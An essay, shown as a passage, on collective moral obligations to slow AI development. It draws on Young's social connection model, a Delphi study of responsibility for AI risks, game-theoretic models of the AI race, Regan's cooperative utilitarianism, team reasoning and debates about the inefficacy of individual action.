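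The stoppage needs a rule for deciding who stays, because at least 600 employees have to stop work and at least 100 have to stay. Each could toss two coins and stay only if both come up heads. About 750 would then stop work, and with so many people the number would almost certainly fall within the limits, without anyone having to draw up a list. But everybody who knows how to monitor the models might be among those who stop. The employees could decide instead that the people with those skills should stay, or that those who could least afford to lose their jobs should. There are reasons for each of these rules, and the employees would have to agree on one before any of them knew whether to stop or stay.

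Rettig (2023), in *Complex Collective Duties & Action-Guidance*, draws a harsher conclusion about large unorganised groups. He says that a duty guides action only if it is clear to whoever has it what *type* of act to perform. "Donate to any charity" passes this test, although it leaves the choice of charity open. But a duty to end global poverty, addressed to everyone, fails because people know only what they are supposed to achieve together. The duty might call for donating, lobbying, teaching or joining a party, and nothing in it gives a person reason to pick one of these over another.

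"We should slow AI development" fails this test too, since nobody has divided the task. Schulz considers proposals that give each person a duty to work out their own contribution, including Collins's view that members ought to act responsively to one another. He accepts that these proposals may be true, but says they amount to telling people to divide up the task and leave open how to do it.

### Who should do more?

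In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about clothing factories where people work long hours for very low pay. Layers of contractors, exporters and brands separate these workers from shoppers. The owner of a small factory can often say truthfully that competitors would undercut him if he paid more, which resembles what Betker says about AI companies. Young thinks we should still blame managers who break the law or abuse their workers. But she argues that everyone who takes part in such a system, including shoppers, shares responsibility for its injustices, even though most of them are not at fault and no one can trace a particular harm to a particular purchase.

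This responsibility looks forward. Young's 2006 version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* describes it as a responsibility to work to remedy the injustice, which people can discharge only by acting together. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) calls it political, as opposed to moral or legal. That leaves shoppers with the question of how much each of them should do, and Young suggests four grounds on which people can think about it:

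- *power*, or how much influence someone's position gives them over the process;
- *privilege*, or how much they benefit from it, and so how much they could give up without serious hardship;
- *interest*, or what they stand to gain from change, which often gives the victims themselves a part to play;
- *collective ability*, or whether they can draw on an organisation that already exists, such as a union or a church.

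Young was writing about existing injustice, so applying her grounds to harms that AI might do in future takes an extra step. The grounds still help distinguish the three readers of Betker's post. The researcher has some power inside her company and probably a good salary, though she may also have an interest in moving fast if she owns shares. The aide has little authority of his own but works for an institution that can pass laws. The citizen has the least power, but he may have a strong interest in change, and he has some collective ability if he belongs to a union.

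The grounds don't provide a way to add these things up. They suggest that the researcher should do more than the citizen, but not how much more or what to do when the grounds conflict. Such conflicts will be common, because the people with the most power over a system tend to have the most to lose from changing it.

Many experts on AI also think that responsibility should fall mainly on those with power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous responses. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on 24 risks, from disinformation to AI-enabled weapons, with each expert covering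 only the risks they knew about. They rated responsibility on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "primarily" responsible.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and organisations that set standards, received 4 or 5 on most of them. Users had "moderate" responsibility at most in the results, although in the paper's later discussion they and some other actors bear "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it mostly got 2 or 3. The experts also thought users and affected people were the most vulnerable to the risks, so they don't expect the people with most at stake to deal with the problem.

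Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for a single rating of responsibility, defined as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). A developer could therefore score 5 because experts think it has a duty to act, because it is the only one able to, or because it causes the harm. These may well go together, but philosophers disagree about whether ability creates a duty, and a combined score cannot help settle that.

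The study is good evidence of what this group of experts believes. They may not be typical, since some volunteered to take part and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. But even a representative survey would report only opinion and wouldn't settle who *ought* to bear the burden. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that more data would not resolve it.

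A company's rating also doesn't transfer to the people in it. Inferring from a developer's score of 5 that a researcher who works there is primarily responsible would repeat the mistake about even numbers. She has some share of what the company ought to do, and the size of that share depends on her position and on how the company divides the work.

### Taking up the share of those who do nothing

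Suppose the audits go ahead, and the auditors want 10,000 hours of help from the staff, which comes to ten hours each. If half the employees give nothing, must the other half give twenty hours each?

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues that a duty to do good is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part. The political philosopher David Miller defends a similar limit on duties of justice. If some people default, they remain responsible for what they left undone, and that responsibility doesn't pass to those who have already done their share. These limits are appealing because it seems unfair to make conscientious people work harder when others are lazy.

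Critics reply that unfairness between helpers matters less than what happens to the people who need help. Suppose two strangers find two children drowning in a pond, and each could easily save both. If one stranger walks away, it would be monstrous for the other to save one child and go home because he had done his half. In a passage Schulz quotes, Schwenkenbecher similarly says that you may give less towards a colleague's farewell present if others aren't paying their fair share, but that doing less seems less acceptable when someone's life is in danger. Schulz agrees that she has a point, but he doubts that emergencies are a good model for most collective duties, because people clearly do argue about fair shares over things like climate change and housework.

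The critics seem right about the pond, where the extra effort is small and a child will die without it. Murphy's limit is more plausible when the extra effort is large or has no obvious end, as it might be for someone trying to make up for everyone who does nothing about AI. The audit falls in between, because ten more hours is a nuisance and whether the work is worth it depends on how serious the safety problems might be.

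What each member ought to do also depends on whether a partly finished audit does any good. If every hour makes the audit a little more thorough, 500 people who give ten hours each have done some good, and it makes sense to say that they have done their share. But if the audit is worthless without all 10,000 hours, their 5,000 hours are wasted if they stop at ten each. They would do better to give twenty hours each, or to find out beforehand that half their colleagues wouldn't help and give none.

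Some shares of a collective duty can't pass to anyone else. An employee can work extra hours to cover for a colleague, but can't sign a demand a second time in the colleague's place. If developers and governments bear most of the responsibility for AI risks, as the experts in the Delphi study think, much of what they ought to do can't pass to others either. For example, if a company fails to test its unreleased models, that task doesn't become the citizen's, because he has no way to test them.

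## What should one person do when the result depends on what others do?

If someone ought to act only when enough others do, she often has to decide before she knows whether they will. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show how confident she needs to be that they will act. Writers on AI usually apply it to countries or companies racing to build the technology, and they disagree about which game describes the race.

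### Two games that are easy to confuse

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both cooperated than if neither did. A traditional arms race is like this. Suppose you govern one of two rival countries and have to decide whether to build more weapons. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to you, and the second is its value to the other country.

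| | They hold back | They build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You build | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other country holds back, your country gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the other country builds, yours gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Both countries reason this way, so both build and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

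In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | They hunt the stag | They hunt a hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| You hunt a hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here you should do whatever the other hunter does. Hunting the stag together and each catching a hare are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by changing course alone, but both do better with the stag. If *p* is the chance that the other hunts the stag, hunting it is worth 3*p* to you and a hare is worth 2, so you should hunt the stag if *p* is more than two thirds.

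Trust solves a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who is certain that his partner will help hunt the stag has no reason to chase hares. But if an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, a country would build weapons even if it were certain that the other country would hold back.

### Which game is the AI race?

A common argument against slowing down is that if we don't build advanced AI, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, whether "they" are a rival company or China. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, argues in a 2026 essay that this framing may make the situation look harder than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would want to rush even if your rival slowed down. But if rushing might kill everyone, you may not want anyone to rush,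 including yourself.

Carlsmith imagines two countries, one of them yours, that could build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If only your country rushes, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world that follows. If only the other country rushes, the risk is 60 per cent, and otherwise it leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and the value of the world that follows is somewhere between that of a world your country leads and one the other country leads.

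To turn this into a payoff table, we need to say how good each world would be and how great the risk is if both rush. The following values are purely illustrative. A world led by you is worth 1, a world led by them 0.6, a shared world 0.8, and extinction 0. If both rush, the risk is 55 per cent, and each country is equally likely to end up leading, so survival is worth 0.8 on average. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the world that follows gives your expected value for each outcome:

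| | They slow down | They rush |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You slow down | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

Slowing down is better for you if the other developer also slows down (0.72 versus 0.50), but rushing is better if they rush (0.36 versus 0.24). If they see the situation the same way, but with themselves as the safer developer, the game is a stag hunt.

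Suppose you don't know what your rival will do, and *p* is the chance that they slow down. Slowing down is then worth 0.72*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) to you, and rushing is worth 0.50*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 0.34*p* = 0.12, so slowing down is better once *p* exceeds about 35 per cent. You can therefore have reason to slow down even if you think your rival will probably rush.

The threshold depends heavily on the numbers. This is what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

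| Change | Chance that they slow down at which you should too |
| --- | --- |
| None | Above 35% |
| A world led by them is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6 | Above 46% |
| The risk if neither rushes is 30% instead of 10% | Above 67% |
| The risk if only you rush is 30% instead of 50% | Above 86% |
| The risk if only you rush is 20% | None; always rush |
| The risk if both rush is 65% instead of 55% | Above 15% |
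| The risk if both rush is 75% | Any; always slow down |

In the row where rushing is always best, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks their own country could build superintelligence fairly safely by itself will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where Carlsmith sees a possible stag hunt. The last row illustrates another of his points, that if a second racer adds enough risk, slowing down is best whatever the other side does.

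People may often be overconfident about their own safety. In a 2023 article for TIME, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob.

Two other analyses question whether states face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. They argue that a race would then increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium can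 serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now.

Carlsmith is also careful to claim only that we shouldn't assume the incentives are as bad as in an arms race, not that they favour slowing down without any means of enforcement. That assumption can be self-fulfilling. On the numbers above, two governments that each give the other a 30 per cent chance of slowing down will both rush, and each will then think it was right about the other.

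He also warns that some actors may not be playing either game, because they don't believe in the danger. A government might put the risk of extinction at zero but otherwise share the values above. If you slow down, it gets 1 by rushing and 0.8 by slowing down. If you rush, it gets 0.8 by rushing and 0.6 by slowing down. It gets 0.8 whether both countries slow down or both rush, so it gains nothing from an agreement, and if it wants the benefits of AI soon, it will prefer that both rush. Reassuring this government that you will slow down only makes rushing safer for it, so you would have to convince it that the danger is real.

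### Slowing down alone or together

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that requires several actors. A company or country that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither option requires anyone else to agree, but the first lasts only until competitors catch up, and the second leaves the danger from those still racing.

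In the table, dropping out while the other country rushes lowers the expected value from 0.36 to 0.24. But an actor that drops out can still publish safety research for others to use. To make up the difference, that research would have to cut the risk posed by the remaining racer from 60 to 40 per cent. Carlsmith mentions other reasons for dropping out, such as slightly reducing the pressure on others to race. An actor might also refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway, and the table's expected values don't account for that reason.

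Collective restraint can come from an agreement, from an international body that checks compliance, or from a law that binds every company in a country. Carlsmith is more hopeful about laws within a country than about agreements between countries, because states exist partly to solve coordination problems like this one. No equivalent authority exists between countries, and he isn't sure it would be good to create one. Countries could still make treaties, as they have for chemical weapons, but they would need a way to check on each other. The chips used to train AI are relatively easy to monitor, but research on better algorithms is much harder, and each country might continue it in secret because it expects the other to do the same.

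### How can everyone be right and the result still be bad?

People can end up in the worse of two stable outcomes even when they want exactly the same thing. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows this with an example about two people, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers are the value of the result for the world as a whole.

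| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Under act-utilitarianism, the theory Regan was criticising, each person ought to do whatever has the best consequences given what the other actually does. If both push, each has done the right thing. The same is true if neither pushes, since pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. In that case, both have done what the theory requires, but the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed.

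Regan's solution is that each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best result. They should then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. If Poof is willing, both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff shouldn't either, because 6 is then the best he can get.

The rule applies even when too few others will join the original plan. If an employee finds only 50 people willing to sign a demand for audits that needs 600 signatures, she should ask what 50 people could usefully do together, such as offering to help with a smaller audit. If she finds nobody, she should do the best she can alone.

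Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who follow it, however many or few, are guaranteed to produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He argues that his rule is adaptable, and that a theory can't be adaptable if it only tells each person which act to perform, because cooperation involves more than the right act. If Whiff and Poof both push because each wrongly thinks it will benefit him personally, they get their 10 units by luck. If both are well-meaning but Poof wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish, they may get only 6. Following the rule therefore requires correct beliefs about who is cooperating.

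A reader of *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, objected that if Whiff or Poof just said "let's both push", act-utilitarians would surely do it. The blogger replied that talking doesn't remove the formal problem. If they agreed to push and then perversely didn't, Whiff would still have made things worse by pushing, given that Poof didn't push. This is right about the theory, but people who have just agreed to push usually do so, and Regan says that his main concern is theory rather than practice.

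Another reader imagined a button that disappears before anyone has time to work out who is willing to cooperate. People who followed Regan's steps would always miss it, while act-utilitarians might push in time by luck. The blogger accepted that this was a problem, but a lesser one, because the agents lose the chance to pick a better option rather than picking a worse one. For someone deciding whether to refuse unsafe work, finding out who else would refuse may be a bigger obstacle than the logic of the rule.

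The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in the comments that one could say that Whiff and Poof *together* ought to push, without saying that either individually ought to push. The blogger found it unclear what force an "ought" has when it applies to a group, since only individuals make decisions.

### Asking "what should we do?"

Economists including Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden have developed one answer to that worry, called *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what the others will do?" She works out the best joint plan and then does her part in it. Although she reasons alone, she compares the options open to the group.

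The standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Blomberg and Petersson use a moral version of it in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, approach a burning building from opposite sides, with no chance to talk. One child is in room one and two children are in room two. The neighbours can save the children in a room only if both of them go there. The table gives the number of children saved.

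| | Benny goes to room two | Benny goes to room one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agnetha goes to room two | 2 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to room one | 0 | 1 |

Agnetha and Benny should obviously both go to room two. But if each asks only what they should do individually, the answer is to go wherever the other goes. This reasoning doesn't rule out both going to room one.

Agnetha could assume that Benny is equally likely to choose either room. Room two would then save one child on average, and room one only half a child. But she knows that Benny can do the same calculation, so she has reason to think that he will probably choose room two, which contradicts her starting assumption. Collins thinks that people can reach justified confidence by starting from even odds and revising them upwards. Blomberg and Petersson doubt that this is rational. They also point out that assuming even odds can lead to the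 worse outcome in other games. In the stag hunt above, for example, this assumption gives hunting the stag an expected value of 1.5, so both hunters would settle for hares.

Team reasoning avoids the problem. Since "We should save the two children" is true and that happens in room two, Agnetha goes to room two. On Bacharach's account, people reason this way because something about their situation prompts them to see it from the group's point of view, not because they decide to. He thought that depending heavily on one another could be enough to prompt this.

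Blomberg and Petersson use this to explain how a group with no decision procedure can have an obligation. Agnetha and Benny can each ask "what ought we to do?", so they don't need to form a group agent that could ask it. They argue that the group has an obligation to take an action if the action would bring about the morally best available outcome, the members can take it together, and each member can, in that situation, see things from the group's perspective and identify the action as an option.

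A demand addressed to the group can also help its members to take the group's perspective. In a talk, Blomberg and Petersson (2020) said that someone who shouts "You must save the two children!" appeals to each neighbour's capacity to think as a group, and may "tip them over" into doing so. Both neighbours already know where the children are, but the shout gets each of them to ask what they should do together.

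If this is right, it is the best defence so far of telling people that "we should" do something. Betker's "we should slow down" may not assign anyone a task, but it could still guide readers by prompting them to look for a joint plan and their part in it. How much it guides them depends on whether they can find such a plan. Agnetha can see the best plan as soon as she thinks of herself and Benny as "we", because there are only two rooms and one has more children, but Betker's readers have many possible plans and don't agree on which is best.

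Blomberg and Petersson are doubtful about shared obligations in large groups. Agnetha and Benny can see each other, each knows that the other's help is essential, and both know what to do once they have picked a room. Blomberg and Petersson contrast them with a state's citizens, who could together overthrow a dictator, and with affluent people, who could together slow global warming. People picked at random from the world's population would have no obligation together just because each of them can think as part of a group in favourable conditions. Researchers on a team who have all seen their model fail a safety test are much more like the two neighbours than a blog's readers are.

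### What if nobody else follows the plan?

The obvious objection to team reasoning is that one person's part in a good plan can be useless or even harmful if nobody else does theirs. If Whiff pushes alone, the outcome drops from 6 to 0. A country that slows down while its rival rushes gets 0.24 instead of 0.36.

Blomberg and Petersson describe a second rescue case. Agnetha can save one child in room A by herself, and Benny can save one in room B by himself. Three more children are in room C, and it takes both adults to save them. If both adults go to C, they save three children. If Agnetha goes to A and Benny goes to B, they save two. But if Agnetha goes to C while Benny goes to B, only the child in B survives, and the child Agnetha could have saved in A dies.

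Let *p* be the chance that Benny goes to C. Agnetha can expect 1 + 2*p* children to be saved if she goes to C, and 2 − *p* if she goes to A. Room C is better if *p* is more than one third. "We should save the three" identifies the right plan, but she can't infer from it that Benny will follow that plan.

Blomberg and Petersson accept that a group can have an obligation without each member having an obligation to do her part. Suppose Agnetha and Benny can save some children only by acting together, but each knows that the other is too weak-willed to help. Neither has to make a pointless attempt alone, yet they are jointly to blame for leaving the children to die. This fits the idea that people should be ready to act even when they are right not to act yet.

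Their answer is less helpful when the two perspectives conflict. Suppose it matters to Agnetha that she herself saves a child, and not only that children are saved. From her own point of view, she may then go to room A, where she is certain to save one, but from the group's point of view she should go to C. Blomberg and Petersson argue that there is no neutral standpoint for choosing between these answers, so if she can switch between the two perspectives, there is no final answer to whether she may go to A. That may be true of moral theory, but she still has to choose a room. It seems reasonable for her to use team reasoning to find the plan worth trying, and then to follow it if Benny is likely enough to do the same. How likely he has to be depends on what is lost if he doesn't.

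### Acting as you would want everyone in your position to act

A person can decide what to do without guessing what others will do. One reason Carlsmith gives for dropping out of a race is wanting to follow the policy you hope everyone in your position would follow, even if you don't expect them to. A company that reasons this way slows down because it would be good if all companies in its position did.

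This differs from team reasoning, which asks for the best joint plan and may give people different parts, and from Regan's rule, which takes account of who is actually willing. Applied to Whiff's choice, the rules compare as follows:

| Whiff's rule | Result if Poof follows it too | Result if Poof won't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do what is best given what Poof does | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Regan's rule | 10 | 6 |
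| Team reasoning | 10 | 0, unless Whiff learns in time that Poof won't push |
| Do what you would want everyone to do | 10 | 0 |

The last rule works well when everyone follows it and badly when someone follows it alone. Regan criticises similar theories for telling each person, in effect, to ignore what the others are doing. The rule can also go wrong even when everyone follows it, if they shouldn't all do the same thing. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 4 if exactly one person pushes, 3 if both push, and 0 if neither does. If both follow the same policy, always pushing yields 3, and pushing with a probability of 80 per cent yields 3.2 on average. They can get 4 for certain only if one pushes and the other doesn't. An order to stop work has the same problem when a few staff must stay to monitor the models.

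The rule also depends on how people describe their position. A company that describes itself as "a company building advanced AI" might want every such company to slow down. If it describes itself as "the most careful of the companies building advanced AI", a policy of dropping out would leave development to less careful companies. Both descriptions could be accurate, and a company that wants to continue will be tempted to choose the second.

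Even so, the rule makes it harder for people to use a low opinion of others as an excuse, which is useful where pessimism is self-fulfilling. Following it openly can also persuade others that cooperation is possible, and public pledges can do the same on a larger scale. The rule also suits people who object to taking part in something even if refusing wouldn't change the result.

### Who is playing?

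The players in the AI race are companies or countries. Grace observed in TIME that the "we" who supposedly must sprint forward usually means researchers in the West, or even the staff of one company. Such a group's payoffs can differ from everyone else's. She wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

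In the model, a government that wants to lead should, by its own values, slow down if the chance that its rival will do so is more than 35 per cent. For a citizen who accepts the same risks of extinction but doesn't care who leads the world as long as people survive, the threshold is about 11 per cent. If the real chance is 20 per cent, the government will rush when the citizen thinks it should slow down, even though they agree on all the risks.

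But the citizen can't choose a row in the table, and the aide and the researcher can't either. The aide's legislator has one vote among many on what the country does, and the researcher doesn't set her company's schedule. To work out what she should do, she would need a different table, with her own options in the rows and the likely responses of her colleagues and managers in the columns.

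## Is there a reason to act when one contribution seems to make no difference?

The researcher may find that the rows of that table are almost identical. If the company will release its next model in March whether or not she signs a letter of protest, the few minutes she spends signing it seem to achieve nothing. Voters and vegetarians face the same problem, because their combined choices matter a great deal but no single choice seems to.

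### The futility argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a version of this thought in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), a chapter on climate change. He asks whether anyone has a moral obligation not to take a Sunday drive just for fun in a car that burns a lot of petrol, and he finds no defensible principle that would create one. He argues that global warming will happen even if the driver stays at home, and that his driving wouldn't cause it unless a great many other people also burned fuel. Nobody can trace a storm or a heat wave to his drive, and giving it up won't make anyone better off.

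An act can cause harm that would have happened anyway. In an example from *It's Not My Fault*, five people are pushing a car with a passenger inside towards a cliff, though three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in still harms the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong says we count the sixth pusher as a cause because he intends the harm and is doing something unusual. The Sunday driver intends no harm and does what millions of others do, so he is more like someone who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood.

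In notes on the chapter, a lecturer objects that the sixth person might push the car for exercise, knowing what will happen, and would still be responsible. That seems right, and it weakens the contrast with the driver, who also knows what emissions do. But it doesn't show that anyone would benefit if the driver stayed at home.

Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks individuals have some duties. If a bridge is unsafe and the government fails to repair it as it should, he says, he has no duty to fill a crack himself, but he does have a duty to press the government to act. Similarly, he thinks it better to enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing else. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) defends the claim about driving again, against objections that include an appeal to the expected harm of driving.

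The lecturer fears that if people needn't drive less because it does no good, they may not need to campaign either, for the same reason. This matters for AI because most of what Betker's readers could do about the pace of development is a kind of campaigning. The citizen could sign a petition, but one more name won't change whether the company heeds it. He could write to his legislator, but the aide will add his letter to a pile. The researcher could resign, but the company will hire somebody else.

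These cases differ from the Sunday drive in that the driver adds a little to a harm, whereas a citizen who doesn't sign only fails to add a little to a benefit. The citizen is therefore harder to blame, but he still needs to know whether signing would do any good.

### A small chance of a large effect

The usual reply is that an act can be worth doing even if it will almost certainly change nothing. Derek Parfit made this point about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Shelly Kagan (2011) extended it to collective problems in general.

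Kagan's example is buying a chicken from a factory farm. The farm won't notice a single purchase, but suppose it raises another 500 birds after every 500th purchase. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 500 chance of triggering the order. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore 1/500 × 500 = 1 more chicken suffering, the same as if the farm raised one bird for each purchase.

The same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose the aide tells the legislator how many letters on AI have arrived, rounded to the nearest hundred. Most letters don't change the reported figure, but about one in a hundred raises it by a hundred, so each letter adds one on average. Field experiments can help answer the separate question of whether the legislator acts on that figure.

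A petition with a single threshold is less convenient, because the chance of tipping it depends on what the signer expects of other people. Suppose an AI company will agree to outside audits of its safety testing if 1,000 people sign. The citizen's signature is decisive only if exactly 999 others sign. He expects about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, which means roughly a two in three chance that the total will fall between 800 and 1,200. If the possible totals follow a bell curve, the chance of any particular total near the middle is about

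1 ÷ (200 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.2%.

If he expects only 500 signatures, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations away, and the chance is smaller by a factor of e^(2.5²/2), or about 23. It comes to 0.009 per cent. The result also depends on how sure he is of his estimate:

| Signatures expected | Standard deviation | Chance that one signature is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 125 |
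| 500 | 250 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 500 | 200 | 1 in 11,400 |
| 500 | 100 | 1 in 67 million |

Suppose signing takes a quarter of an hour. If a signature has a 1 in 500 chance of being decisive, signing is worthwhile when the audits would be worth more than 125 hours of the citizen's time, counting the benefit to everyone. If the chance is 1 in 11,400, the audits would have to be worth about 2,850 hours. Audits that made a widely used model noticeably safer would easily be worth either amount. If the chance is 1 in 67 million, they would have to be worth nearly 17 million hours, and it is far less obvious that they would be.

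Resigning is a much larger sacrifice than a quarter of an hour, so the researcher needs a better chance of making a difference, or more at stake, to justify it. If she would lose the equivalent of 2,000 hours of work by leaving, a 1 in 500 chance of stopping a project justifies resigning only if stopping the project is worth at least a million hours. People who think the project might kill everyone will say it is worth far more than that, while those who expect the harm to be modest will tell her to stay and argue.

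### Slack in the system

Defenders of the expected-value reply say that a small chance of making a difference can be worth taking. They often add that the expected effect of one act is about the same as the average effect of all such acts, as it was for the chickens. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this second claim is often false because people know too much about the systems they are trying to affect.

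He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts that read "Hooray for consequentialism!" and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them every month. Richard always prints 20,000, because they cost almost nothing to make, and sells the surplus to a neighbour who burns it in his stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so the purchase that crossed that threshold would cause 5,000 more shirts to be printed. But a customer who knows all this also knows that sales won't come close to 18,000.

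Suppose sales vary around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one purchase is decisive is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson calls this kind of slack a *buffer* and stresses that its reliability matters more than its size. In the last two rows of the petition table, for example, the gap between the expected total and the threshold is 500, but halving the standard deviation makes the chance nearly 6,000 times smaller.

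He finds buffers in many real systems. When someone switches off the lights at home, the voltage in the neighbourhood changes by an amount too small for the power company to measure. Ranchers who lease public grazing land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. An AI company may have buffers too, such as a long queue of applicants for every post, or a communications office that sends the same polite answer to every petition.

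Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts that nobody can show without empirical evidence that the expected effect equals the average effect. But he thinks Budolfson exaggerates how often the two differ. Buffers tend to move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase is less likely to be decisive but has a larger effect if it is. Many effects also take years to appear. Lower profits this year may not change how many cattle a rancher raises, but they might discourage someone else from becoming a rancher.

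Hedden's other reply is that real shoppers know much less than Richard's customers, to whom Budolfson gives the exact threshold and the sales history. Shoppers have no idea how close the chicken industry is to its next threshold, and Hedden doubts that even experts do. Someone that ignorant should spread their guesses over a wide range, which is like having a large standard deviation in the petition table. Hedden treats elections as an exception because voters know roughly how close they are to the threshold from polls and the voting rule. If one candidate has a clear lead, the chance of casting the decisive vote really is tiny.

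The petition falls between these cases. The citizen may be able to see how many people have signed, much as a voter can read the polls, but companies rarely announce how many signatures would change their decisions.

Hedden's argument also assumes that thresholds don't tend to lie far from actual demand. He notes that this would be false if Richard deliberately set up his business so that sales never approached a threshold, but thinks this unlikely in a global market with many independent producers. The assumption is less safe for a petition to a single AI company than for chickens, because the company can set its own threshold. If its managers expect 1,000 signatures, they can resolve to ignore anything below 10,000. Budolfson makes a similar point about factory farmers, who could in theory produce extra waste on purpose so that no boycotter ever made a difference. The citizen's chances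 are probably better where the people he wants to influence can't move the threshold, as when a law sets the number of signatures needed to force a vote.

If the slack does make one signature useless, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, points out that it may make a group's signatures useless too. If Richard sold 16,000 shirts last month, 2,000 new customers could turn up without making him print more. Likewise, if a petition will reliably stall at 500 signatures, another 100 people achieve as little by signing as one person does. What one person should do then doesn't conflict with what the hundred should do, because none of them has much reason to sign. They would do better to look for another 500 supporters, or to make a demand that needs fewer.

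### Can an act help without making a difference?

Some contributions seem too small to matter even when they certainly have an effect. In one of Parfit's cases, many wounded men are dying of thirst in a desert. An equal number of people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will be driven to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man perhaps one more drop, and no man would notice the loss of a drop. Similarly, a researcher who works a little more slowly out of caution might delay a model by an hour, which nobody would notice.

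Hedden thinks that contributions like these must sometimes make a difference. He discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which many people each turn up the current in a torture victim by an amount the victim can't detect. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it clearly isn't. So at least one step must make the pain worse, even though the victim can't tell which. This is a good reason to think that a contribution can make a difference nobody notices. But each person still has only a chance of making a difference, and that difference may be tiny.

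In *Featured Philosop-her*, Julia Nefsky (2016) offers a reply that doesn't rely on chances. She is sceptical of the appeal to expected value because, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she thinks it leaves people with either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very small difference. She starts instead from the answer people ordinarily give when asked why they bother, which is that it could help. She denies the assumption, which most philosophers make, that an act helps only if things would have gone worse without it.

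She thinks some causal contributions are superfluous and so don't help. Her test, roughly, is whether the outcome might still not come about because too few people make that kind of contribution. While the cart is filling, the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, so adding a pint makes progress towards relieving them. Once there is more than they could possibly drink, another pint achieves nothing. Similarly, someone who signs the petition after the company has given in can't help to win the audits, but the citizen who signs when it has 400 names can, even if it ends up with 1,300 and would have succeeded without him.

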